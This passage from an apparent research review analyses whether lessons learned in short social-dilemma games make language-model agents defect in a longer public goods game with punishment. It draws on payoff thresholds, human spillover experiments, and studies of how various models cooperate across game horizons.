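Cooperating gains 2T − 2 points if the partner plays grim trigger and loses 1 point if the partner always defects. It is at least as good on average when p(2T − 2) ≥ 1 − p, which gives

p ≥ 1/(2T − 1).

In a three-round game, p must be at least 1/5. In a ten-round game, 1/19 (about 5%) is enough, because the player risks 1 point for a possible gain of 18.

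This assumes that the grim-trigger partner will still cooperate in the last round if nobody has defected, but many partners won't. Madmoun and Lahlou found that agents commonly stopped contributing in the final round of the target game, regardless of which lessons they had read.

Suppose instead that a cooperative partner is willing to cooperate for only the first k rounds and then defects regardless. The best plan against this partner is to defect one round sooner, in round k. Compared with always defecting, this gains 2(k − 1) points, so the condition becomes

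p ≥ 1/(2k − 1).

| Rounds for which the partner will cooperate | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 9 | 6% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | Early cooperation cannot pay more |

The formula no longer depends on the length of the game. Extra rounds help only if the partner would cooperate in them. A partner who defects only in the last round raises the threshold from 1/5 to 1/3 in a three-round game, but only from 1/19 to 1/17 in a ten-round game.

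Backward induction still applies here. Each player wants to stop cooperating one round before the other, and if both follow this reasoning to its end, k falls to zero. Whether defecting from the start is a mistake therefore depends on how many steps of this reasoning the other players follow.

### How people play when they know the last round

People usually stop well short of full backward induction, at least at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Participants in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games, each with a new random partner. Every game lasted four rounds for some groups and eight for others, and participants knew the length in advance. The payoffs were either "easy" or "difficult". The difficult payoffs gave participants more to gain from defecting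 and more to lose from cooperating alone.

Embrey and colleagues wanted to know whether people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, or because long games make cooperation more valuable. They measured this value with a threshold like the one above: how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger for playing grim trigger to earn as much as always defecting. They chose payoffs that made this threshold about the same in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game.

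| Game | Probability of a grim-trigger partner needed | Cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | About 40% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy, four rounds | About 40% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 85% | Fell to about 20% |

The two middle games produced similar cooperation although one was twice as long, so the number of rounds seems to matter mainly because it changes the value of cooperating. By the same measure, Madmoun and Lahlou's two-player payoffs give a threshold of 33% for three rounds and 6% for ten. If agents behave like people, many would cooperate at the start of even the three-round game, and a ten-round version would favour cooperation more than any game in the table.

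Expecting defection was sometimes right in these experiments. In the difficult eight-round game, always defecting was the most profitable strategy at both the start and the end of the session. A lesson to defect from round 1 would have been bad advice in the easy version, where the best strategy was to cooperate until round 7 or 8 at first, and until round 5 or 6 by the last game.

With experience, people moved slowly toward backward induction. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of experience. Embrey and colleagues recount that Selten and Stoecker found in 1986 that the final run of defection started earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came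 later. Both can happen at once, because beginners often defect and then return to cooperation. As they learn to cooperate up to a chosen round, their first defection comes later, even though the round they choose may be getting earlier.

Cooperation may not unravel completely. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The usual round of first defection moved earlier for several days, and then cooperation stabilised. About 40% of the players never wanted to be the first to defect, even when this cost them money. With Madmoun and Lahlou's payoffs, a player with a 40% chance of meeting such a partner would average 18.2 points by cooperating until the last round and 11.6 by always defecting, even if all other partners defected from the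 start.

Evidence also suggests that people know roughly what to expect. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues and concluded that it predicted behaviour well. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants to predict their partners' actions and found the predictions generally accurate, whether or not the game had a known end. Replacing such a prediction with the lesson that "everyone will defect" can therefore leave a player worse informed.

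### How people respond to punishment

Fehr and Gächter provide the human evidence closest to the target game. Their participants knew they would play exactly ten rounds. In the fixed groups, the same four people played the game both with and without punishment.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
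| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Groups reshuffled every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Groups reshuffled every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Backward induction predicts zero contributions in every condition. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens. Contributions also jumped as soon as people could punish each other, even among those who had just seen contributions decline over ten rounds without punishment.

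These players made free riding a poor choice for a selfish person too. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68% of that round's income to punishment. If the other three gave 17 tokens each, a free rider would have 40 tokens before punishment and about 13 after. A player who also gave 17 would have 30, minus any small punishment.

Fixed groups at first earned less with punishment than without it, but they earned more from round 4 onwards, and about 20% more by the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. An agent that judged the punishment game by its first rounds could easily conclude that cooperation wastes tokens.

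Fehr and Gächter suggest that groups contain selfish people, conditional cooperators (who cooperate as long as others do), and people willing to pay to punish free riders. Without punishment, a cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, so a few selfish players can reduce contributions across the whole group. The same group can keep cooperating if its members are able to punish free riders.

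Falling contributions are weak evidence that everyone in a group is selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to people who want to contribute, but a little less than the others do. If each person tries to stay slightly below the average, the average keeps falling. An agent could draw an accurate lesson about the old game from such a decline and still misjudge how the same players would respond to punishment.

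Language-model agents may not behave like these people. In one set of trials without lessons or messages, Madmoun and Lahlou's agents contributed 48% of their tokens, so their co-players were far from always defecting. But the average payoff was 184.4 tokens, which implies that each agent lost about 55 tokens to punishment by the others and spent about 18 punishing them.

An agent that gave nothing would have saved about 58 tokens compared with an average contributor. Free riding would still have left it better off unless it attracted at least 58 extra tokens of punishment, roughly double the average, or led the others to contribute less. Human groups would probably have punished a free rider that much. It's less clear that these agents would have, because one of them complained of heavy punishment for an average contribution and some of Teo's agents punished high contributors more.

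### How the expectation can make itself true

Madmoun and Lahlou call the pessimism a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and the two-player calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose 40% of agents would play grim trigger without a lesson, and the rest would always defect. Cooperating until the last round is then the better plan in both the three-round and the ten-round game. If every agent is then given a lesson to defect from round 1, each cooperator who follows it lowers p for everyone else. If half of the cooperators follow it, p falls to 20%, the threshold below which defection is the best reply in the three-round game. In the ten-round game, about 87% of them would have to follow it to reach the threshold.

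Cooperation is more fragile in a group of four than with a single partner. In a ten-round, four-player prisoner's dilemma, suppose a single defection makes every cooperator defect from then on. If the other three players decide independently, cooperating is the better choice only when each is at least about 41% likely to be a cooperator, compared with 5% for a single partner.

A shared lesson also makes the players more alike. If the other three are either all cooperators or all defectors, the threshold for the ten-round game drops back to 1/19. Giving all the players the same text is therefore risky if the text is pessimistic, but could help a great deal if it encourages conditional cooperation.

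Kreps and colleagues describe a related trap in their second model, where each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. The players can then cooperate until near the end, but they can also defect from the first round on. Even if both are sure that the other has this preference, they will cooperate only if each expects the other to, much as in a stag hunt.

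Once everyone defects, the record of play supports the lesson that agents should expect defection. An agent that checks its prediction finds that the others did defect, and an agent that tries cooperating alone scores worse than if it had defected. Neither can tell from this record what would have happened if the agents had not learned the lesson.

Expecting defection can be an individual or a collective mistake. An agent makes an individual mistake when it misjudges the other players and would have earned more by acting differently, given their strategies. A group makes a collective mistake when all its members defect, each correctly expecting the others to do so, although a different shared expectation would have left everyone better off. Correcting one agent's beliefs fixes an individual mistake, but it may not fix a collective one, because every agent's beliefs may already be accurate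 and an agent that changes alone will lose.

The DeepSeek agent could have made either kind. It could not have learned from its prompts that its co-players had read the same lessons, which would have been a much better reason to predict mutual defection than the lessons themselves. The agent misjudged its co-players if they were ready to contribute, but if they had already decided to defect because of the lessons, its forecast was correct for a reason it did not know about.

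### A testable definition

A lesson is overgeneralised when it lowers cooperation in a setting where, given how co-players behave without the lesson, cooperating would pay more.

The comparison has to use co-players that have not read the lesson. Otherwise, a lesson persuasive enough to make everybody defect would always count as correct. "Pay more" refers to the agent's own payoff, because a group can gain from cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, even a single round, where defecting is each player's best choice.

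Cooperation can also rise while payoffs fall. When Madmoun and Lahlou let agents send one-word messages in the punishment game, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. A lesson that reduced contributions in a group like that might have left the agents who read it better off.

Testing the definition requires two experiments. The first compares how much agents cooperate after reading the lesson with how much they cooperate after reading a neutral text. The second places one agent among co-players that have read no lesson. In some trials the agent defects from round 1, and in others it cooperates conditionally until near the end. The co-players must be free to respond to the agent's moves, because cooperation raises the agent's payoff mainly by changing what they do later. If the lesson reduces cooperation and the agent earns more by cooperating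 conditionally than by defecting from round 1, the lesson is overgeneralised.

By this standard, a lesson to defect from the first round would be overgeneralised among the people who played Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game, but not among those who played the difficult one. For the target game, the evidence covers only the first experiment. It is firmer than the average payoffs alone could show. The preprint gives standard deviations of 22.7 tokens for the control group and 40.1 for the full curriculum, so the gap between their average payoffs is almost seven standard errors. The second experiment would show whether a lone agent that ignored the lessons could have earned more by contributing among agents that had never read them.

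## Do people carry defection from short games into long ones?

People also bring habits from one game into another, which economists call behavioural spillover. Experiments have found little sign that people who learn to defect in short games keep defecting in long ones, although defection does seem to carry over in some other settings. If people did keep defecting in long games, learned pessimism in agents would resemble a familiar human error.

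### From short games to long ones

In the closest human counterpart, run in 2016 at the Kellogg School of Management, 168 people played two sets of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The probability that a game continued after each round was 1/8 in the short set and 7/8 in the long set, so games averaged 1.14 and eight rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 4 points instead of Madmoun and Lahlou's 3, and the other payoffs were the same. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the continuation probability is at least 1/4, a condition only the long games met. Everyone played 25 rounds of each set, some starting with the short games and others with the long ones.

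Cooperation rose as soon as people moved from short games to long ones, from 18% in the last round of the short set to 55% in the first round of the long set. People who had started the session with long games opened them at a similar rate (p = 0.49 for the difference), so playing 21 short games first had not made people noticeably slower to cooperate. They also seemed more forgiving afterwards, because more of them played tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperation when the partner does, and fewer played grim trigger.

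This doesn't prove that the short games had no effect, since the 168 people played in only 14 sessions and those in the same session influenced one another. But Duffy and Ochs reported a similar result in 2009. In their experiment, participants who had changed partners after every round started cooperating as soon as they could stay with the same partner.

People can also start cooperating again after cooperation collapses, even when the next game is no longer than the last. In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, Camerer and Knez (2000) had ten pairs play a five-round prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. Each player chose a number from 1, full defection, to 7, full cooperation. By the end of the first game, 15 of the 20 players were choosing 1. At the start of the second game, only 6 chose 1 and another 6 chose 7, compared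 with 3 who chose 7 at the start of the first game. The sample is small, but cooperation rose even though it had just collapsed between the same partners.

Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, changed the reward for cooperation instead of the game's length, and also found that playing a game in which cooperation was difficult did not reduce cooperation in a later, easier one. This is weak evidence, because the draft gives no cooperation rates and only 16 people played the harder game first.

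### From long games to short ones

At Kellogg, people adjusted more slowly when they switched from long games to short ones. Cooperation was 48% in the last round of the long games and 40% in the first round of the short ones, then declined as people gained experience. They seem to have kept cooperating out of habit after it was no longer worthwhile.

However, people who began the session with short games started out cooperating in them at about the same rate (p = 0.84), and their cooperation declined similarly. The experimenters attribute this to a habit of cooperating that people bring from daily life, where they usually meet the same people again. Even the first choices were more cooperative in long games than in short ones, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that people choose almost at random until they understand the game.

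The only later effect of the order was that cooperation in the short games ended up lower among people who had played the long games first, perhaps because the contrast made it clearer that cooperation couldn't last. In Chang's experiment, though, cooperation learned in the easy game raised cooperation in the difficult one, and the effect persisted. Chang also cites a 2018 experiment by Duffy and Fehr that found no spillover between repeated stag hunts and repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

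### How experience changes cooperation when the rules stay the same

Knowing how firmly people learn to defect in one game helps us judge whether they will carry defection into a new one. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students each play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each session used one continuation probability, either 1/2 or 3/4, and one of three reward values for mutual cooperation.

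The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game. "Risk dominant" means that grim trigger earns more than always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to use either strategy.

| Status of cooperation | Games starting in the first 10 rounds of the session | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 29% | 5.5% |
| An equilibrium, but not risk dominant | 31% | 22% |
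| An equilibrium and risk dominant | 47% | 71% |

With experience, people learned to defect even in some games where cooperation was an equilibrium. Defecting may have been the better response to the partners they met, so learning to do it was not necessarily a mistake.

The horizon had little consistent effect on beginners. With the middle reward, 54% cooperated in the first round of their first game when the continuation probability was 1/2, but 37% did when it was 3/4. Over all games, the rates were 19% and 61% respectively. At Kellogg, where the continuation probabilities were 1/8 and 7/8, people responded to the horizon from their first choice. They may have noticed the difference sooner because it was much larger.

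Dal Bó and Fréchette also found a small error that resembles learned pessimism. People were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous game had lasted longer, even though the continuation probability never changed and the length of one game therefore gave no information about the next. With the middle reward and a continuation probability of 3/4, each extra round in the previous game raised the chance of opening with cooperation by about 1.8 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of reward and continuation probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people were unsure how long games would last and revised their estimates after each one. So short games can make people somewhat less cooperative, at least when nothing draws their attention to the rule that sets the length.

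People also learned from their partners. Meeting a partner who cooperated in the first round raised a person's chance of cooperating at the start of the next game by 7 to 34 percentage points, depending on the rules. Generalizing from one partner to the next was more reasonable, since future partners came from the same group.

### Carry-over into a different kind of game

Madmoun and Lahlou's target game differed from the earlier games in more than length, so experiments that change the type of game are also relevant. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for less than 20 minutes. One group had a 7/8 chance of another round after each one and learned to cooperate. The other group had a 1/8 chance and a higher payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and mostly defected. Both groups then played games with partners they would meet only once.

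In the first experiment, 96 people chose how much to give in several such games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other receives a share without making any choice. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% on average, while those from the defecting environment gave 9.5% and also contributed less to a public good. A further experiment with 237 people online found a similar gap in the dictator game, 27.4% against 16.5%, even though the recipients had not taken part in the earlier games. The difference is therefore hard to explain as a reaction to former partners or as a prediction of what the recipient would do.

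Another 122 people played games in which they could pay to reduce someone else's earnings. Those from the cooperative environment spent more on punishing selfish behaviour towards a third person. In a public goods game, the two groups punished low contributors about equally. People from the defecting environment tended to punish larger contributions more heavily when the other player had given at least as much as they had. People from the cooperative environment did not, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). If the tendency is real, it resembles the misdirected punishment that Teo saw among language-model agents.

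The spillover into giving depended on how people made decisions. Peysakhovich and Rand used three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers to test whether people stop to check their intuitions. The earlier environment clearly affected giving among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no significant effect among the 31 who got them all right. This fits the idea that repeated play forms a rule of thumb, which people can override if they think about the new situation.

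These experiments had no group that skipped the first stage or played something neutral, so they can't show whether the gap between the two environments came from cooperation making people more generous, defection making them less so, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand expected people in countries with strong institutions to behave like the cooperative group without any preparation. If they are right, the defecting environment caused most of the gap, and the result is closer to learned pessimism.

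In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (2010, final version published in 2012), Bednar, Chen and colleagues looked for spillovers between games played at the same time. Some of their 212 participants played one game with one partner, and others played two games at once, each with a different partner. Each session lasted at least 200 rounds, so players could gain by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

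Both players cooperated in 56% of rounds when they played only the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 41% when each also played a second game, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The type of second game may have mattered more. Both players defected in 46% of rounds when the selfish action in the other game was best for everyone, compared with 23% when the other game rewarded taking turns (p = 0.10). The selfish game was also the easiest to play, so extra mental effort probably doesn't explain the higher defection. But each combination had only six groups, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

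Bednar and colleagues argue that habits spread from games with predictable play to games with more varied play. They measured variation by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of rounds that end in each of the four possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 if every round ends the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. It was 0.02 for the selfish game and 1.68 for the prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, habits would spread readily from a game in which everyone soon defects.

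Successful coordination can carry over into later games too. In another part of their experiment, Camerer and Knez had pairs first play a coordination game with numbers from 1 to 7. Both players earned most if both chose 7, but choosing a higher number than the partner cost money. Nearly all pairs settled on 7. When they moved to the five-round prisoner's dilemma, 71% chose full cooperation in the first round. Among the pairs who had played no coordination game, 15% did so in their first prisoner's dilemma and 30% in their second.

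The effect was much weaker when the prisoner's dilemma used the numbers 1 to 3 instead. Full cooperation began at 50%, compared with 29% and 42% in the control games, and the difference was not significant. People may have carried over the number 7 as much as any trust in their partner. But they expected their partner to do the same, since 20 of the 24 players predicted a 7.

In groups of three, coordination often failed. At the start of the prisoner's dilemma that followed, 22% of people from failed groups chose full cooperation, compared with 73% from successful groups. Failure may have left people roughly where they would have started rather than making them more pessimistic, since the rate was 15–30% in pairs that had not played the coordination game first. Camerer and Knez did not test groups of three without that game. Most of the successful players had also begun in pairs and practised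 for longer.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict most on generosity. The Kellogg participants played a dictator game before and after their repeated games. They gave about 25 units out of 100 the first time and 19 the second, whether they had just finished the short games or the long ones. Peysakhovich and Rand found that recent defection made people less generous. If that held here, participants who had just played the short games should have given less than those who had just played the long ones.

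The Kellogg experimenters suggested that cooperation in their long games, at roughly 55%, was too low to form a habit. But cooperation reached only 58% in the cooperative environment of Peysakhovich and Rand's punishment experiment, and that environment still affected how people punished. A better explanation may be that everyone at Kellogg had experienced both environments before their giving was measured, so the two groups differed only in which environment came first.

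The results on cooperation are easier to reconcile. At Kellogg, the experimenters stopped between the two sets, read out the new continuation probability and tested whether people had understood it. The long games also gave people a selfish reason to cooperate. A dictator game doesn't, so players can keep an old habit without losing anything. Bednar and colleagues' participants played two games at once, which may have made it harder to treat each one separately. Even a brief spillover can matter when a game has several equilibria, because the first few moves may determine which one the players reach.

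### How these people differ from the agents

The Kellogg result is reassuring about people, but it doesn't show that the agents behaved unusually, because its long games had no known last round and the agents knew theirs would end after ten rounds. Fehr and Gächter's participants are a closer match for the new punishment stage because they knew which round was the last. Their contributions rose as soon as they could punish.

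A larger difference is how the players learned about the earlier games. People had played those games themselves and seen their partners' choices. They could remember that defection had worked in games that usually ended after one round, and judge for themselves whether this still applied. The agents had only a few sentences from Claude, which already contained a recommendation.

Written advice may also carry over to new games more readily than experience does. In Camerer and Knez's experiment, relabeling the actions was enough to weaken the carry-over. But a written lesson to "defect" can apply to a choice of tokens as easily as to a choice between two actions. The lesson also stays in the prompt beside the new rules throughout the target game, so the agent's situation is more like playing Bednar and colleagues' paired games than finishing one set of games and starting another.

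The name "learned pessimism" also recalls learned helplessness, in which animals given inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks even when they can. The comparison is loose because the animals repeatedly experienced a lack of control and then largely stopped trying, while the agents read that an action scored well and chose it.

A closer human test would give people written advice from games they had never played. Some would read Claude's lessons and others a neutral text, and then all would play the same ten-round game with punishment. If the lessons lowered people's contributions too, the cause would more likely be the way the experience was passed on than anything peculiar to language models.

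## Do language models tell short games from long ones?

The participants at Kellogg cooperated more as soon as a new continuation probability made cooperation worthwhile. If a language model doesn't make this adjustment without a lesson, its failure to make it after reading one is weak evidence that the lesson had any effect.

The clearest test uses an agent that normally defects in short games and cooperates in long ones. If it defects in a long game after reading a lesson from a short one, the lesson has overridden a distinction the agent could make. A lesson can't reduce cooperation in an agent that already defects whatever the game's length. It may lead an agent that cooperates at every length to start defecting, but that agent hasn't mistaken a long game for a short one, because length never affected its choice.

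### Games with and without a known end

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Madmoun and Lahlou's. The prompts called the two actions L and R and avoided the game's usual vocabulary.

One version of the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, and the other said exactly ten. Each model played against itself and the other four. Every model cooperated in every round when the end was unknown, and four of the five still did when it was known. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game with a known end, but never earlier.

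The other four models cooperated in the last round, although defecting would have earned them more points whatever their partners did. GPT-5 earned 32 points against each of them, while they earned 27. An agent that defected from the first round would have earned only 14 points against a partner playing grim trigger. GPT-4o played grim trigger in another part of the study, so an agent that had learned to defect immediately could have lost many points among these models.

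Madmoun and Lahlou's agents seem to have paid more attention to the end of the game, since they often stopped contributing in the last round. Their instructions may explain the difference. Pal and colleagues' standard prompt said only that the final reward was the total number of points. When they added "Maximize your own number of points" to a version with no announced end, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Madmoun and Lahlou gave all their agents a similar objective. One sentence in the prompt can therefore determine whether a lesson to expect defection is right about the other players.

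### Does the chance of another round matter?

Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. Claude and Llama each used the same strategy at all four values. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 returned to cooperation less readily after both players had defected.

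The lowest continuation probability tested, 0.5, was just high enough to support cooperation with these payoffs, so ignoring the probability was not necessarily a mistake. Llama played grim trigger throughout, which was an equilibrium at all four values. The test would have to include lower probabilities to show whether a model notices that cooperation has stopped being worthwhile.

The same limitation applies to a test in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models. In its prisoner's dilemma, universal defection was worth 1 point a round and full cooperation was worth 2. The continuation probabilities were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all above the threshold of 0.5, and average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 respectively.

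In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared six models with the human participants in Dal Bó's 2005 experiment. Some games had a known length of one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths. With the payoffs used, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54, a threshold that only the 0.75 games meet. The table shows how often players cooperated.

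| Average length | People, known end | People, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 rounds | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 rounds | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

People cooperated more as the continuation probability rose. The models cooperated more when the game ended at random, but the probability had little effect on how much they cooperated.

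The first row shows that wording can matter more than the actual horizon. A game that continues with probability 0 is a one-round game, and people treated the two descriptions alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of games described as lasting one round and in all those described as having no chance of continuing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 25% and 62.5%. The other four models averaged about 9% under both descriptions.

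Claude may have responded to the mention of continuation but not to the stated probability. Experience may also have affected its behavior, because each session included all three lengths. Two other models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, cooperated at most 9% of the time under any description.

Teo found a similarly limited response in the Qwen 2.5 family. Only the largest instruction-tuned model contributed more when the public goods game could continue after any round than when it had a known end, by 1.8 to 3.3 of its 20 tokens. Yet at all but one temperature setting, it still contributed its usual amount in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo attributes this to the model recognising a type of game and retrieving a suitable response, without working out what the number of remaining rounds implies.

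### Changing the future while keeping the past fixed

In a repeated game, the horizon can affect the opening moves, which affect what the players see and do later. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) removed this complication by giving models the same scripted record of play and changing only the instructions about the future.

Liu and colleagues tested seven families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages: after initial training on text, after training on examples of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. All the choices took place in round 41. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that this was the last round. In the other, they told it that there was a 99% chance of another round, that the other players would see its action, and that the goal was to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

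The table shows averages across all 21 models. Claims in the traveler's dilemma are on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest), and the other figures are percentages of choices.

| Game | What the figure measures | Last round | Play continues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool game | Taking less from a shared resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 |
| Donation game | Paying to benefit others | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 |
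| Volunteer's dilemma | Paying for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.0 |
| Assurance game | Joining a project that needs enough contributors | 72.9 | 75.1 | +2.2 |
| Trust game | Investing, or returning part of an investment | 73.9 | 75.4 | +1.5 |
| Public goods game | Contributing | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Size of the claim | 53.2 | 40.7 | −12.6 |

Only the changes in the common-pool game and the traveler's dilemma clearly exceed the variation between model families. Each is about four standard errors in size, while the changes in the other games are at most about one standard error. The common-pool effect also grew with training, from 6 points in the text-trained models to 14 and then 25 at the later stages.

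In the public goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time even when they knew that no more rounds would follow and that withholding would earn them more. A lesson that made them defect would lower their cooperation, but without one, their choices hardly depended on how many rounds were left.

In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, models made lower, more competitive claims when they expected play to continue. Both players do well if both make high claims, but the lower claimant receives a bonus and the higher one a penalty. The continuing prompt may have had opposing effects, since a longer future gives players a reason to cooperate while an instruction to maximise points can make them more selfish, as it did in Pal and colleagues' experiment. These effects could also have cancelled out in the public goods game, but Liu and colleagues changed the instructions together, so their test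 can't separate them.

A second test in the same study suggests that the near-zero effect on public goods contributions depends on the set-up. Liu and colleagues showed models from the two later training stages saved records of real games and asked them for a short rationale before each choice. The models contributed 6 to 7 percentage points more when play continued than when the round was the last. When the records were hidden, the increase was about 7 points for models trained on examples and 17 for those with further training.

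Writing a rationale may have helped the models take the future into account, but the payoffs also differed from those in the first test, and results varied widely between model families. The second test is closer to Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment in that their agents also wrote out their reasoning before acting, although their models were much larger.

### Capable models that defect without a lesson

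Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected almost every time in four dilemmas played only once, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The recent models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3-30B. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games.

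Defecting in a single game suits the objective the models were given, but if they also defect in longer games, the reason is harder to diagnose.

The models cooperated more when the games repeated with a continuation probability of 0.8, especially in the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% the payoff from full cooperation, the average rose from 10% to 77% in the prisoner's dilemma but only from 3% to 33% in the three-player public goods game, where cooperation could also have been an equilibrium. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free rode in the first round of the repeated public goods game. Immediate defection like the DeepSeek agent's would therefore not have been unusual for any of these models, even without a lesson.

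Other experiments show much more cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. In the cooperation games, overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
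|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the end of the game, because its cooperation stayed above 54% through round 9 and then dropped to zero. Claude's decline was probably more a response to its opponents, fixed programs that included some defectors. Claude cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, so a pessimistic lesson could barely have changed its behaviour. These figures are less certain for Claude and Gemini 3 Pro, which played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

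Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected when Tewolde and colleagues had them play a game once, but cooperated about 70% and 57% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. The studies used different instructions and opponents, but the contrast fits Tewolde and colleagues' own finding that repetition makes these models more cooperative.

Affonso also found that new versions can behave very differently from old ones. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. The newest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors that may cooperate at different rates, so anyone testing for learned pessimism needs a new baseline for each model.

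### Reasoning models and free riding

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often cooperate less than comparable models that answer directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in single games. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Direct model / reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
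|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o divide its decision in the public goods game into steps, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with 15. The model wrote the steps itself, and one example was to "ensure self-interest", so the content of the steps may have mattered as well as their number. Madmoun and Lahlou required agents to reason before acting, which could therefore have lowered cooperation in all their conditions, including the control.

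Reasoning models also cooperated less in repeated games. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 for ten rounds of a public goods game, without giving them any lessons to read or telling them how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated almost all the time and earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gradually cooperated less and o1 more, but overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

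Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a game closer to Madmoun and Lahlou's. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each. Each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one where they could not. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

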